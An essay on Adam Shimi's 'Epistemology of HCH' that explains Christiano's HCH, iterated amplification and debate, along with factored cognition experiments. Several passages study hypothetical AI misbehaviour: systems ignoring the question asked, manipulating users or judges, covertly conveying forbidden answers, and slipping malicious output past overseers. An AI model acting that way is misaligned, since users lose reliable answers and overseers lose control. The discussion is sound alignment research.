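# Adam Shimi's "Epistemology of HCH": how to judge claims about Humans Consulting HCH

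## What HCH is and how Shimi sorts the claims made about it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment devised by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can call on further copies, without limit. Nobody could build this, but it serves as a target for training. Christiano hoped that an AI system that imitated HCH might give the answers the person would reach after very careful thought. Some people claim that HCH is safe, others that it is powerful, and others that it is neither. In 2021 Adam Shimi argued that these claims are of different kinds, and that each kind needs different evidence.

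### The definition

Christiano defined HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he published in January 2016 and reposted in November 2018. In his definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. When Hugh asks it a question, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy in turn. The letter H stands for whichever person plays Hugh's part. Christiano said this definition had plenty of problems but was the best way he then knew to specify precisely a person's "enlightened judgment", meaning what the person would conclude about a question after all the thinking they would want to do.

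The definition fits in one line. Write H(Q, M) for the answer H gives to question Q with machine M at hand. Then HCH is a machine M such that

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

M stands on both sides of the equation, which is where the recursion comes from, and also the trouble.

A commenter named Vaniver gives the example of a mathematical conjecture under Christiano's post. H reads the conjecture and cannot prove it, but sees that a proof would follow from three lemmas, A, B and C. H asks the machine about each lemma separately, and each question goes to a different copy of H. The copy with A is also stuck, but sees that A would follow from Aa, Ab and Ac, and asks about those. The copy who receives Aa finds it easy and sends back a proof. The copy working on A reads the answers to its questions (a lemma may be true, false or undecided) and either writes a conclusion about A or asks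 about some new part of the problem. H does the same at the top with A, B and C. No copy has to work through the whole proof. Researchers use the term factored cognition for solving a hard task in small parts, with each person seeing only their own part.

### Why the questions have to get smaller

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked Christiano how the recursion ever ends. If H passes each question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. For such an H, H(Q, M) is M(Q), so the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q). Every machine satisfies this, including one that gives the same answer to every question.

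Kennaway's remedy was for H to ask only questions "smaller" than the one H is answering, in some ordering that cannot descend forever. H answers the smallest questions unaided, those answers determine the answers to the next smallest, and so on, so exactly one machine fits the equation. Vaniver suggested that H attach to each question a record of the chain that led to it, so that a copy can notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A copy can also report that they made no progress.

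Without such discipline, HCH may have strange solutions as well as empty ones. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always returned it would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that H alone does not determine HCH when the chain of questions never ends, and said he would not count on a method magically finding the good solution. So anyone who asserts what HCH would answer is also assuming something about how H asks questions.

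Kennaway also suspected that, if the questions do shrink, the tree only gives the answer H would have reached alone, but faster. This is a fair objection if H has unlimited time, but less so if H has an hour, because the tree may then contain more work than anyone could do in a lifetime. Rafael Harth, also commenting under the post, made the role of time explicit by treating HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time each copy has to think. The time a copy spends waiting for the copies below it must not count toward its limit. Harth thought it unclear whether any person, given an hour per copy, would yield superintelligent answers.

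Researchers now call the original version weak HCH, in which H asks a copy one question and gets one answer back. This is wasteful because copies in separate branches can't communicate. As Vaniver noted, they might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Strong HCH, a later extension, allows longer exchanges between H and a copy, and lets them pass references to material too large for anyone to read.

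### What a machine could realise

Since no machine can run HCH itself, Christiano defined versions that one could run. HCH with a predictor uses a prediction algorithm P, and its output is P's prediction of what H would say after consulting HCH with that same predictor. This is easy to confuse with P's prediction of what the ideal HCH would say, which is generally better. But a builder can record what a person says after consulting a real system, which isn't possible for the ideal. Max-HCH uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns to produce whatever earns a high score. Its output is what the algorithm produces when set to maximise H's rating, and H may consult max-HCH before giving that rating. In another variant, a prediction market replaces the predictor.

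None of these can be more capable than the algorithm or market inside it. Christiano hoped that they would be just as capable and would stay faithful to H's enlightened judgment, but he was not confident of either. He guessed that max-HCH could probably match the algorithm inside it and that the other two probably could not. He also thought the two hopes conflicted, because a guarded H is more likely to get a system that reflects their interests but gets less out of it.

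Iterated amplification, or IDA, is Christiano's proposal for approximating HCH by training. It begins with a model that imitates H working alone. H then answers harder questions by consulting copies of that model, and a second model learns to imitate the result. H consults copies of the second model, a third model learns to imitate that, and the cycle repeats. The third model therefore imitates H consulting imitations of H, who consult further imitations of H. Each round adds a level to this tree, so if the imitation were perfect, the models would get closer to HCH with every round. In a comment on Christiano's post, Harth described a construction like this and pointed out that reaching HCH would take infinitely many training steps. Real imitation is also imperfect, and each round builds on the errors of the last.

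In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the winner. The researcher Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called debate closely related to IDA and compared the tree of questions implicit in IDA to the one in HCH. She wanted an alignment technique to provide an overseer who knows everything the model knows, and she presented debate as an efficient way to get one. It is efficient because it needs a judge only at the end of one path through the tree, whereas HCH needs a person at every point. Suppose one debater's answer rests on lemmas A, B and C. If the opponent attacks A, the debate moves to the lemmas that support A, and the two continue down that branch until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. If a false step anywhere would lose the game, good play should in principle favour the answer that the whole tree would have given.

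### The confusion Shimi saw

Because both proposals aim at HCH, a question about HCH can easily be about something else. Shimi, an alignment researcher, took this up in *Epistemology of HCH*, published in early 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on alignment. He said that he, like others, was confused by the various uses of the idea. His example is the question "what can HCH do?" Someone asking it may want to know how powerful the scheme is in general, which questions it can answer for a given person, whether it is aligned with that person, or whether it is competitive, meaning that it can do about as much as AI built without the safety method, at about the same cost. Each reading needs its own assumptions, and two people who read the question differently can disagree at length without contradicting each other.

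Shimi's remedy comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists normally work inside a paradigm. A paradigm is a shared way of framing a phenomenon that determines which of its features matter, how to study them, and what counts as knowledge about them. Kuhn thought most research consists of solving the puzzles a paradigm raises. Shimi proposes perspectives on HCH that serve the same purpose, which he calls more abstract and less expansive than the paradigms of the natural sciences. In Kuhn's history a new paradigm displaces an old one, but Shimi wants to keep all his perspectives because none is sufficient alone.

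Shimi first considers treating HCH as an explanation of a phenomenon, and rejects this perspective. In the natural sciences, an idea often explains something that happens, such as lightning or oxidation, and researchers check it against old observations and use it to predict new ones. If HCH explained anything, it would be enlightened judgment, which nobody has ever observed. Shimi goes back to an earlier text in which Christiano defined his "considered judgment" about a question as what he would say after a few days with all the usual tools, plus an oracle that instantly reports his considered judgment about anything else. That process does not exist, so there are no observations of it to compare with HCH. It is therefore beside the point to claim empirical confirmation for HCH as a theory of good judgment, or to object that it has none.

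### Three perspectives

Shimi uses three perspectives on HCH. For each, he explicitly states what HCH is and which questions matter, and he conveys the standards of evidence through his discussion.

| Perspective | What HCH is taken to be | Which questions matter | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical abstraction | A precise stand-in for the vague idea of enlightened judgment, made for the purpose of aligning a question-answerer | Which intuitions lie behind enlightened judgment? Which of them matter for alignment? Does HCH respect them? | Fit with intuitions in clear cases, simplicity, arguments and counterexamples |
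| Intermediary alignment scheme | A target that real training methods try to approximate | How closely can a real system approximate HCH? What can it do, and at what cost? | Trials of limited versions, with measurements of performance and cost |
| Model of computation | A formal machine, with an algorithm or oracle in place of H | What can the machine compute, with what resources, and how does it compare with other models? | Proofs: algorithms, impossibility results, structural requirements |

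The middle row has the least familiar name, and Shimi admits he had trouble choosing it. He explains it by comparing HCH with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an older proposal that equates a person's real wishes with the ones they would have if they were fully informed, could weigh every option at leisure, and understood their own biases. That proposal gives a builder a clearer goal but no hint of how to reach it, while HCH provides a structure to imitate. HCH is "intermediary" because it offers this structure but is not a procedure someone could carry out, as IDA and debate are.

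HCH is hard to study as a model of computation because it includes a person. Nobody can prove theorems about a human being, and Christiano's conditions on H, such as "cooperative" and "reasonable", are about as hard to formalise as good judgment itself. So this perspective replaces the person with a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or an oracle. Shimi jokes that the result is really OCO, "Oracles Consulting OCO".

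### Sorting three claims

One claim about HCH is that, if built on an altruistic person, it would ignore the question it was asked and answer a more important one. Shimi derives this claim from Joe Collman's question-ignoring argument about debate and classifies it under philosophical abstraction. Judging it means checking HCH against the intuition that an enlightened judgment about a question should answer that question. Data on HCH's resource use or speed are irrelevant to the claim.

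In an exchange about HCH's power, cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a tree could solve with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think. Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass references, and said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of work, so the dispute is over whether the task can be divided, not whether there is enough labour. This claim belongs with the view of HCH as an intermediary alignment scheme. The exchange offers two intuitions and no data, and settling the matter takes trials of the kind that the research organisation Ought ran on a small scale. A successful trial would still not show that H ought to trust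 the answers, because this perspective assumes that HCH is worth approximating.

Abram Demski's work provides an example of the remaining kind of claim, which treats HCH as a model of computation. He recast HCH as a bounded reflective oracle, a formal device for answering questions about machines that can consult that same device. He saw no reason to expect HCH to have, by default, certain guarantees of rationality that a rival formalism offers. His analysis leaves out the wise person whose judgment a reader might expect HCH to represent. Shimi explains that this is deliberate, because Demski was studying a model of computation. To contest such a result, a critic would have to find a fault in the proof or the definitions, or argue that real people have some property that the formal H lacks.

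Other claims fall under more than one row. cousin_it also asked whether a system that approximates HCH would settle on the right solution to the defining equation. Only the philosophical abstraction determines which solution is right, while whether training reaches it is a question about the intermediary alignment scheme. Shimi acknowledges that most research on HCH draws on more than one perspective. He also grants that there may be other useful perspectives, and that his own may be less useful than he thinks. This caution is warranted because he supports his classification with only three pieces of work, one for each row, which he picked himself. Still, the cases it clarifies are enough to justify using it to ask what would settle a given claim.

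### Reception

The post drew little direct response. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter in one sentence per perspective and added no opinion, though he gave one on several other items in the same issue. His wording differs from Shimi's in one place, where he describes the intermediary alignment scheme as something that "arguably would be aligned if we could build it". This leaves open whether the scheme would be aligned, a question Shimi sets aside when he takes this perspective.

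Later in 2021, Shimi extended the idea to alignment research in general. He argued that alignment researchers were working on a problem that had not yet arisen, about a technology that did not yet exist, so they could not simply predict and test as scientists do or tinker as engineers do. In his view, they had to borrow ways of producing knowledge from wherever they could, and they seldom stated which one they were using, which made their work hard to teach and criticise. He most liked to borrow from theoretical computer science. Complexity theorists, for instance, have proved that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Shimi read the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system's competence does not fix its goals, as the same type of barrier: it rules out any argument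 that a system will be benign merely because it is competent.

In a later exchange in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, Shimi said he had shared his models of epistemology with the organisers of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The models dealt mostly with the value of productive mistakes and how untidy most scientific progress looks in the historical record.

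## Judging whether HCH captures a person's enlightened judgment

*Epistemology of HCH* uses people's intuitions about enlightened judgment in place of the missing observations. The first step is to list the intuitions that seem firm. The second is to ask how much each one matters for aligning a question-answering system. The third is to look for arguments that HCH satisfies the intuitions that matter, and for cases in which it violates them.

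### Intuitions in place of data

Shimi mentions three intuitions about enlightened judgment. It should draw on many perspectives, not only the most obvious one. It shouldn't change unless new information comes in. And a judgment about a question should answer that question.

He takes his standard for using them from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment. Kosoy suggests doing philosophy somewhat like science. Just as scientists prefer simple theories that fit the observations, philosophers can prefer simple theories that fit intuition where it feels reliable, as in cases that are simple, familiar or already much discussed. They can also apply a theory to new cases and see whether its conclusions come to seem right after enough reflection. Kosoy calls this pragmatic and doesn't claim to have a complete method for philosophy.

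By this standard, HCH can fail some intuitions and still be a good abstraction. A scientific explanation only has to cover the most important features of a phenomenon, and for Shimi, how people want to use HCH determines which features are important. He isn't looking for the one true account of enlightened judgment. So a critic who finds a counterexample also has to show that the failure matters for aligning a question-answerer.

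HCH may not fully meet the demand for many perspectives. H can tell a hundred copies to approach the same problem differently, but they are all the same person, with the same blind spots. This probably matters little for a mathematical proof, but it may matter a lot for a moral question, because we would hope to lose some of our blind spots by becoming enlightened.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes a similar procedure in an essay on building AI systems that do "human-like philosophy". Philosophers revise their judgments about cases and their general principles in light of each other until they reach what they call reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith adds that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a new case. People may still want it done in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. If so, HCH has the advantage of starting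 from a particular person, but two people could carry out this check carefully and still disagree.

Shimi compares HCH with an older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky defines CEV as having the desired properties, such as full information, but doesn't say how to construct it. CEV can't overlook a relevant fact, because a volition that did wouldn't be CEV. But anyone who recommends HCH has to argue that its structure has the properties CEV has by definition.

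Like CEV, some proposals for language models name the desired result without giving a procedure that anyone could inspect. The post *Alignment* suggests giving a model the goal, in plain English, of doing what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. This relies on the model to understand the phrase, which its author expects it to do better as it becomes more capable.

### The question-ignoring argument

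The intuition that a judgment should answer the question looks the safest of the three, and Joe Collman's question-ignoring argument puts it in doubt. Collman, an alignment researcher, first made the argument about debate, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. His example is the question "What is 2 + 2?" One debater, Alice, answers "4". The other, Bob, ignores the question and describes something people could do at once to reduce the risk of human extinction. Bob adds a convincing argument that rewarding him is best for the world. Collman expects the judge to choose Bob, for these reasons:

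1. A judge who cares about consequences is always really asking which decision would be best for the world by their own values. The official question is only part of that.
2. When enough is at stake, the judge acts on this concern, even if the instructions are to pick the better answer to the question.
3. With perfect debaters, a great deal is always at stake, because they could be supplying extremely valuable information. Delay is costly too. Collman roughly estimates that the expansion of the universe puts two more stars beyond reach every second, and that the expected loss from each second wasted on extinction risk is far greater.
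4. The most valuable information will usually have nothing to do with the question. Bob could say "4, and by the way...", but if answers have a length limit, the judge is in effect choosing the best possible message of that length, and the "4" takes up room.
5. The judge has already read Bob's plan, whoever wins. The reason to reward Bob is that it trains the debaters to offer information like this in future.

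Collman is over 99% confident that this is a problem when debaters play perfectly before human judges of this kind, but much less sure that it is one in practice. He expects trouble soon after a system becomes better than its users at deciding what to ask next. Debaters would gradually go from clarifying the question to extending it, then to appending other material, and finally to ignoring it.

The second premise depends most on who the judge is. Choosing a judge who follows rules regardless of consequences might help, but Collman doubts that anyone would do so in all circumstances, however persuasive the debaters, and he wouldn't want a system with the values of a person who did. Limiting debates to yes-or-no questions would solve most of the problem in practice but make the system much less useful.

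The argument is shorter for HCH, which has no judge or debaters. H writes the output, so nobody has to persuade H to reward anything. In a later discussion of HCH, Collman gave a deliberately contrived case in which H is asked "What is the capital of France?" but knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. An H who cares about the world answers "42", and so HCH does too. In a more realistic case, HCH might know of a question whose answer would do a thousand times as much good as the answer the user wants. Collman concluded that HCH responds to text with text, and that it answers the question only when H would.

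The intuition fails for an H like this, but it is less clear that this counts against HCH. Enlightened judgment was supposed to be a proxy for what people truly want, and a user who understood the situation would want "42". A defender of HCH could say that the intuition is wrong in this case. But someone who needs their questions answered reliably, perhaps because they chose them carefully for safety, can't depend on HCH to do so.

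### Objections to the argument

A commenter on Collman's post objected that the judge can use Bob's plan and still mark "4" as correct. Collman agreed that the plan's usefulness is not in itself a reason to reward it. His reason for rewarding it is the effect on training. He gave another commenter the example of someone in a burning building who asks when to have lunch. One debater says the building is on fire and the other suggests one o'clock. Collman thinks hardly anyone would reward "one o'clock", because that would teach the debaters to keep quiet about fires. He conceded that if the effect on training were the only reason to ignore questions, the debaters would probably start answering them again once training ended.

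The objection is weaker against HCH because HCH gives only one answer, whereas a debate judge has two and can use both. If HCH's answer doesn't have room for both "Paris" and "42", H has to choose between them.

The first commenter also argued that rewarding non-answers is either good, in which case there is no problem, or bad, in which case a rational judge would know this and refuse. Collman's argument would therefore need a judge whom the debaters can manipulate. Collman replied that he wasn't assuming a perfectly rational judge, and that every human judge has weaknesses a perfect debater could exploit. He was more worried about telling good non-answers from bad ones, which is equally a problem for HCH. If a well-functioning system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, an ignored question is no longer strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

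David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, raised a different objection in 2022. He thought iterated amplification was meant to produce a first research assistant that would help people design a better system later. Such an assistant could be meek, working on whatever question people gave it, even a badly chosen one.

Collman didn't object to a meek assistant, but he had seen no argument that amplification would produce one. The usual argument for amplification is that the model starts out aligned because it imitates a person. An assistant that keeps to its task when the person wouldn't is no longer imitating the person, so its alignment needs some other justification. Rejecting off-task answers wouldn't provide that justification, because it leaves H's motives unchanged. If H believes that only "42" can save the world but isn't allowed to say it, H will look for a permitted way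 to convey it.

Udell could answer that people do dull work all the time while more important problems wait, so a sensible H might depart from the task only rarely. Collman replies that H may first find a strong reason to depart just when the assistant becomes useful for its main purpose, because information that lets someone build a second powerful AI system has enormous consequences.

### HCH as a person thinking for a long time

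People often describe HCH as equivalent to a person thinking for a long time. If this were literally true, much of the checking would be unnecessary, because a person's enlightened judgment is close to what they would conclude after thinking for a long time. Commenters scrutinized the description in March 2021, on a post by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about getting good work from language models that know more than the people supervising them.

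John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. The owner can hire a lawyer, but the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, so the contract will usually be worse than one written by an owner who knows the law. Shah suggested that the owner might do just as well after studying law for a year, and that iterated amplification could make such long thinking practical. Wentworth replied that amplification adds people rather than time, so he saw no reason to expect the same benefit.

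Cotra explained the intuition with the example of buying a house. She might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. With enough time, she could investigate them all herself. If she had many copies of herself instead, each could check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until they had a single winner to report to her.

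Wentworth replied that this assumes the problem can be split up, and Cotra agreed. Her example is favourable because the buyer knows the pieces in advance and can judge most of them separately. Learning law is less like this, because after a year of study the owner will notice questions they couldn't have asked at the start, and it isn't obvious that any number of copies with a day each would notice them.

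Shimi cited his own post to say that the claim goes back to Christiano's early definition of considered judgment, but he left open whether the claim is true. The definition supports the claim less than he suggests, since it gives each copy a few days and doesn't say that these days add up to one person's long reflection. Christiano said that the comparison holds if all goes well, and that nobody knows whether it will. He also thought it unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" would mean, and noted that such a person might not stay aligned either.

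Wentworth's main objection was that HCH isn't structured like one person thinking for a long time. He thought it was more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone thinks briefly and passes on a message. Shah agreed that the two weren't literally equivalent, but said the safety argument needs only a weaker claim, that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert. In his view, the comparison to one person thinking for a long time was mostly a way to make this claim plausible.

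Wentworth found Shah's version more sensible, and factored cognition experiments can test it. But it is a claim about capability. If a team drafts a contract as well as an expert, that doesn't show what the owner would want after long reflection. Anyone who falls back on Shah's version needs a separate reason to believe that the answers express H's enlightened judgment.

### Whether the copies keep H's values

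One such reason would be that every copy in the tree has H's values, so the answer at the top reflects them too. Udell examined how this could fail. He defined an adversarial question as one that changes a copy's goals so much that it stops answering in good faith. That copy might then slant its answers to manipulate the copies above it.

Udell considered several sources of such questions. Political ideologies show that text can persuade some people to abandon their old goals, though he thought a carefully chosen H would mostly resist. Threats worried him more. Suppose a copy runs a theorem-proving program and gets a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of H unless H acts in a certain way. Even a level-headed H might give in. More generally, an unrestricted search through possible texts could turn up strings that change a reader's goals in ways nobody has imagined.

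Udell proposed giving H a rulebook that forbids dangerous searches, limiting the length of messages between copies, and having extra copies inspect the others' work for signs of corruption, which would roughly double the resources needed to run HCH. Christiano had guessed that only messages of about six common words would be guaranteed safe, and Udell was inclined to agree. Udell concluded that the problem was tractable, but that the solution would make HCH slower and sometimes lead it to decline to answer.

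Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical problems of alignment, thought Udell was overselling these remedies. Under the suggested rulebook, H might refuse questions about politics and decision theory. Wei Dai asked whether people would then have to give up on HCH's help with moral and social progress. Udell thought so, at least for the first system, because people reason so badly about politics. This may be acceptable for a research assistant, but it greatly weakens the defence of HCH as enlightened judgment, since moral and political questions are among those on which people most need such judgment.

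Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, thought HCH could go wrong without any adversary. He borrowed the term "attractor" from dynamical systems to describe a set of messages where an H who receives one tends to send out another from the same set. Very sad text could be an attractor if reading it leads H to write more very sad text. The attractors to worry about are those where H's normal reactions correct small drifts from the pattern in the next message. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into passing it on is less of a worry, because a small copying error could break it. Steiner expected the lasting attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. He thought the tree would amplify H's psychological weaknesses along with H's reasoning, making its answers worse. Udell found this persuasive and said he had been thinking mainly of cases like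 the flashing lights.

Steiner also thought HCH depended heavily on philosophical luck. If H is in an unproductive frame of mind, every copy starts in that same frame and interprets the others' answers through it. A copy of H made on a different morning might lead the whole tree to a different conclusion about the same question, though intuitively an enlightened judgment shouldn't change without new information.

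Steiner called much of this speculation, and Kosoy had a good reply to the more pessimistic reading. She argued that if people can solve the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them should solve it too, and that if the imitation is bound to end up in some strange attractor, so is their own research. Steiner answered that HCH differs from ordinary research because it copies a single psychology and passes far less between copies than a person remembers from one day to the next. Kosoy suggested using many people and longer working sessions, which would ease both problems. Her argument makes a reasonable case for HCH as a way of doing research, but it doesn't establish that HCH captures enlightened judgment, which was supposed to improve on ordinary research.

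### How good HCH has to be

How much these doubts matter depends on the training method. In July 2023 Jan Leike was helping to lead OpenAI's effort to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years. He favoured recursive reward modeling, in which people judge a model's work with help from models they have already trained. In a discussion of the plan, Christiano said that the argument for Leike's approach depends on whether teams of weaker agents can catch a stronger agent's misbehaviour, and not on HCH being good, as the argument for iterated amplification does. Leike described the question as whether a smart system could sneak something malicious past a motivated human with an equally smart AI assistant.

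Wei Dai then asked for the positive arguments that HCH is good, having found few. He pointed out that human reasoning is unreliable even among experts. Most professional decision theorists, for example, seem to favour a theory that he regards as mistaken, and almost everyone is overconfident about morality. He asked Christiano what reason a future historian would give for HCH having been a good target for AI despite these problems. Copying an unreliable reasoner many times doesn't provide such a reason unless the copies correct one another's errors more often than they repeat them.

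Carlsmith has since argued for a lower standard, under which an AI system's values, and its way of extending them, need not be exactly right as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the situations that actually arise. He thinks recognising most catastrophic behaviour as wrong, such as killing everyone, takes no subtle philosophy. HCH could meet that standard despite many of the failures above. But he makes an exception for manipulation, where he thinks even basic safety requires highly capable systems to extend human concepts in ways people would endorse, including to cases people can't understand. HCH is vulnerable here because, by Collman's account, even a perfectly aligned HCH would manipulate its users whenever they would, on reflection, want it to.

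## Judging whether HCH can be approximated at a competitive cost

Treating HCH as an intermediary alignment scheme means assuming that HCH is what we want and asking, as *Epistemology of HCH* does, how closely a real system can approximate it and how competitive the result would be. Christiano has said that the argument for iterated amplification depends on HCH being good, so the assumption matters a great deal for that method. But granting it lets us set aside enlightened judgment for now and examine tasks, error rates and costs.

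### Finding a decomposition and checking one

Whether HCH can do much depends on factored cognition, a phrase people use for two hypotheses. Strong factored cognition says that H can find a good way to split a hard question and then combine the answers. Weak factored cognition says only that H can check a split that someone else supplies. In the earlier example of the mathematical conjecture, H has to think of lemmas A, B and C under the strong version, but under the weak version H only has to see that the conjecture would follow from them.

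HCH needs the strong version, because the tree contains nobody but H. Iterated amplification needs it too, since in every round H splits the questions and combines the answers, and the next model learns from the result. Debate can manage with the weak version, because the debaters find the tree and the judge only checks it. In exchange, debate assumes more of the AI systems, which must be able to find a good tree and expose the flaw in a bad one. (Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can locate, threaten that last ability.)

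If H can check splits, perhaps H could also find a good one by brute force, trying many and keeping whichever one passes. This takes an enormous budget for any useful question. A search wide enough to find a good split may also turn up a bad one that passes the check.

So if researchers hand their participants a finished decomposition and the participants do well, that is better news for debate than for HCH.

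### The size of the tree

The exchange between cousin_it and Christiano gives a sense of scale. With ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about 3 million person-years. Nine-tenths of that is at the bottom, where a billion copies have a day each and nobody to ask. Christiano thought this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. cousin_it, who doubted that a day was enough even for calculus, asked him to describe a typical day for people at different levels, but the thread contains no reply.

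That description would have been useful, because the total is a poor guide to how much thinking can build on earlier thinking. If every copy sends out all ten questions at once, no line of thought passes through more than ten people. If each copy waits for one answer before asking the next question, the lines can be far longer, but then each copy has to absorb what others have found before adding anything, and one who needs the whole day for this contributes nothing. An optimist can answer that no single copy has to hold all the knowledge, and that a formal theory, at least, can be spread over many people, but nobody has shown this for a problem as hard as general relativity.

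The tree's size is less of an obstacle to iterated amplification than it looks, because H consults ten copies of the current model, and each copy's answer stands in for an entire branch. Very roughly, a ten-level tree requires ten rounds of training, and each training example takes one person-day and ten model calls. But by the last round, each call has to replace 111,111,111 person-days of work. Whether the method is competitive depends largely on whether training can compress that much work into one answer.

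### Ought's trial with people

Ought reported a small experiment in factored cognition in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. In some trials the expert was at least 90% sure the claim was true, and in the others at least 90% sure it was false. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step without the others. They estimated either how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, or how likely a subclaim was given the quotations.

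Ought combined the estimates by a weakest-link rule, under which a single rejected step is enough to reject the whole claim. It analysed 49 trees, 24 of them for true claims, and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance.

The deepest trees had two layers of argument and 4.2 steps on average. For these, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91. Its recall, the share of true claims it accepted, was 0.42. Its accuracy over all 49 claims was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting everything.

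Even these modest figures are inflated, because Ought chose its settings after seeing the results. Several judges estimated each step, and Ought had to decide how to pool their estimates and how high the pooled figure had to be. The best setting used almost the lowest estimate for each step and accepted anything above 23%. Accuracy fell to 0.59 when Ought took the 25th percentile and required 50%, and to 0.55 when it took the median and required 75%. Trees with one layer reached 0.65 at their own best setting, and Ought said its results did not show whether the second layer made a significant difference.

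Ought also examined nine cases in which judges accepted a false claim. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in eight, the individual steps were too complex. One of these claims was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties. This was clear from the whole review, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations, and no short quotation showed it.

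Of twelve true claims that judges rejected, eight involved mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever calling it that, and a few quotations don't convey the effect. Ought expected larger trees to help with such evidence. That seems right for some of these cases, but a larger tree also has more steps where someone can make a mistake.

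An expert who had read everything built the tree, so the trial tested the weak version of factored cognition. It gives little evidence about whether H could have built a tree, as HCH requires.

### Small errors in large trees

The weakest-link rule can scale badly. Suppose, for illustration, that judges accept each step of a sound argument 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. They would then accept a sound argument with 4.2 steps with probability 0.9^4.2, or 0.64, and one with 20 steps with probability 0.9^20, or 0.12. At 4.2 steps, Ought's recall of 0.42 would correspond to accepting about 81% of sound steps. As trees grow, the rule catches more false claims because there are more places to notice a problem, but it ends up rejecting nearly everything.

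Voting can fix this if the mistakes are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried it with a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

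Their system, MAKER, used a fresh call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded badly formatted answers and very long ones, which often came from confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without an error.

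The mathematics explains why so few votes are enough. Suppose a call is right with probability p, where p is more than one half, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the vote comes out right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting all s steps of a task right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power s. If one call in a thousand is wrong, a million-step task will almost certainly fail without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of error at each step to about one in a billion, and the whole task then succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s log s. In the 20-step illustration above, the same voting would raise the chance of success from 0.12 to 0.97.

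However, that last figure depends on the judges' mistakes being independent. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, one move took 18 rounds of voting because the same wrong answer kept coming back. In the examples Meyerson and colleagues print, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. Similarly, several of Ought's judges would often look at the same step and miss the same gap in the evidence. HCH is especially exposed to this problem because all the votes come from copies of one person, so if H finds a bad argument convincing, asking three copies won't help much.

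*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of the general principle that splitting a long task and cross-checking the parts can reduce errors to near zero. It excludes ordinary debate between language models from this principle, because debaters can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

MAKER also tests only execution. Its designers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and they describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open problem. In a smaller experiment, they had gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems by itself and vote on the splits as well as the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This comes closer to testing the strong version of factored cognition, although long multiplication is an unusually familiar decomposition.

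### Models that divide the work themselves

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (*Recursive Language Models*, 2025) went further and left the decomposition to the model on a range of tasks. They keep a long input in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes code that inspects the input, splits it into pieces and calls a language model on them. Those calls can make further calls, down to a fixed depth.

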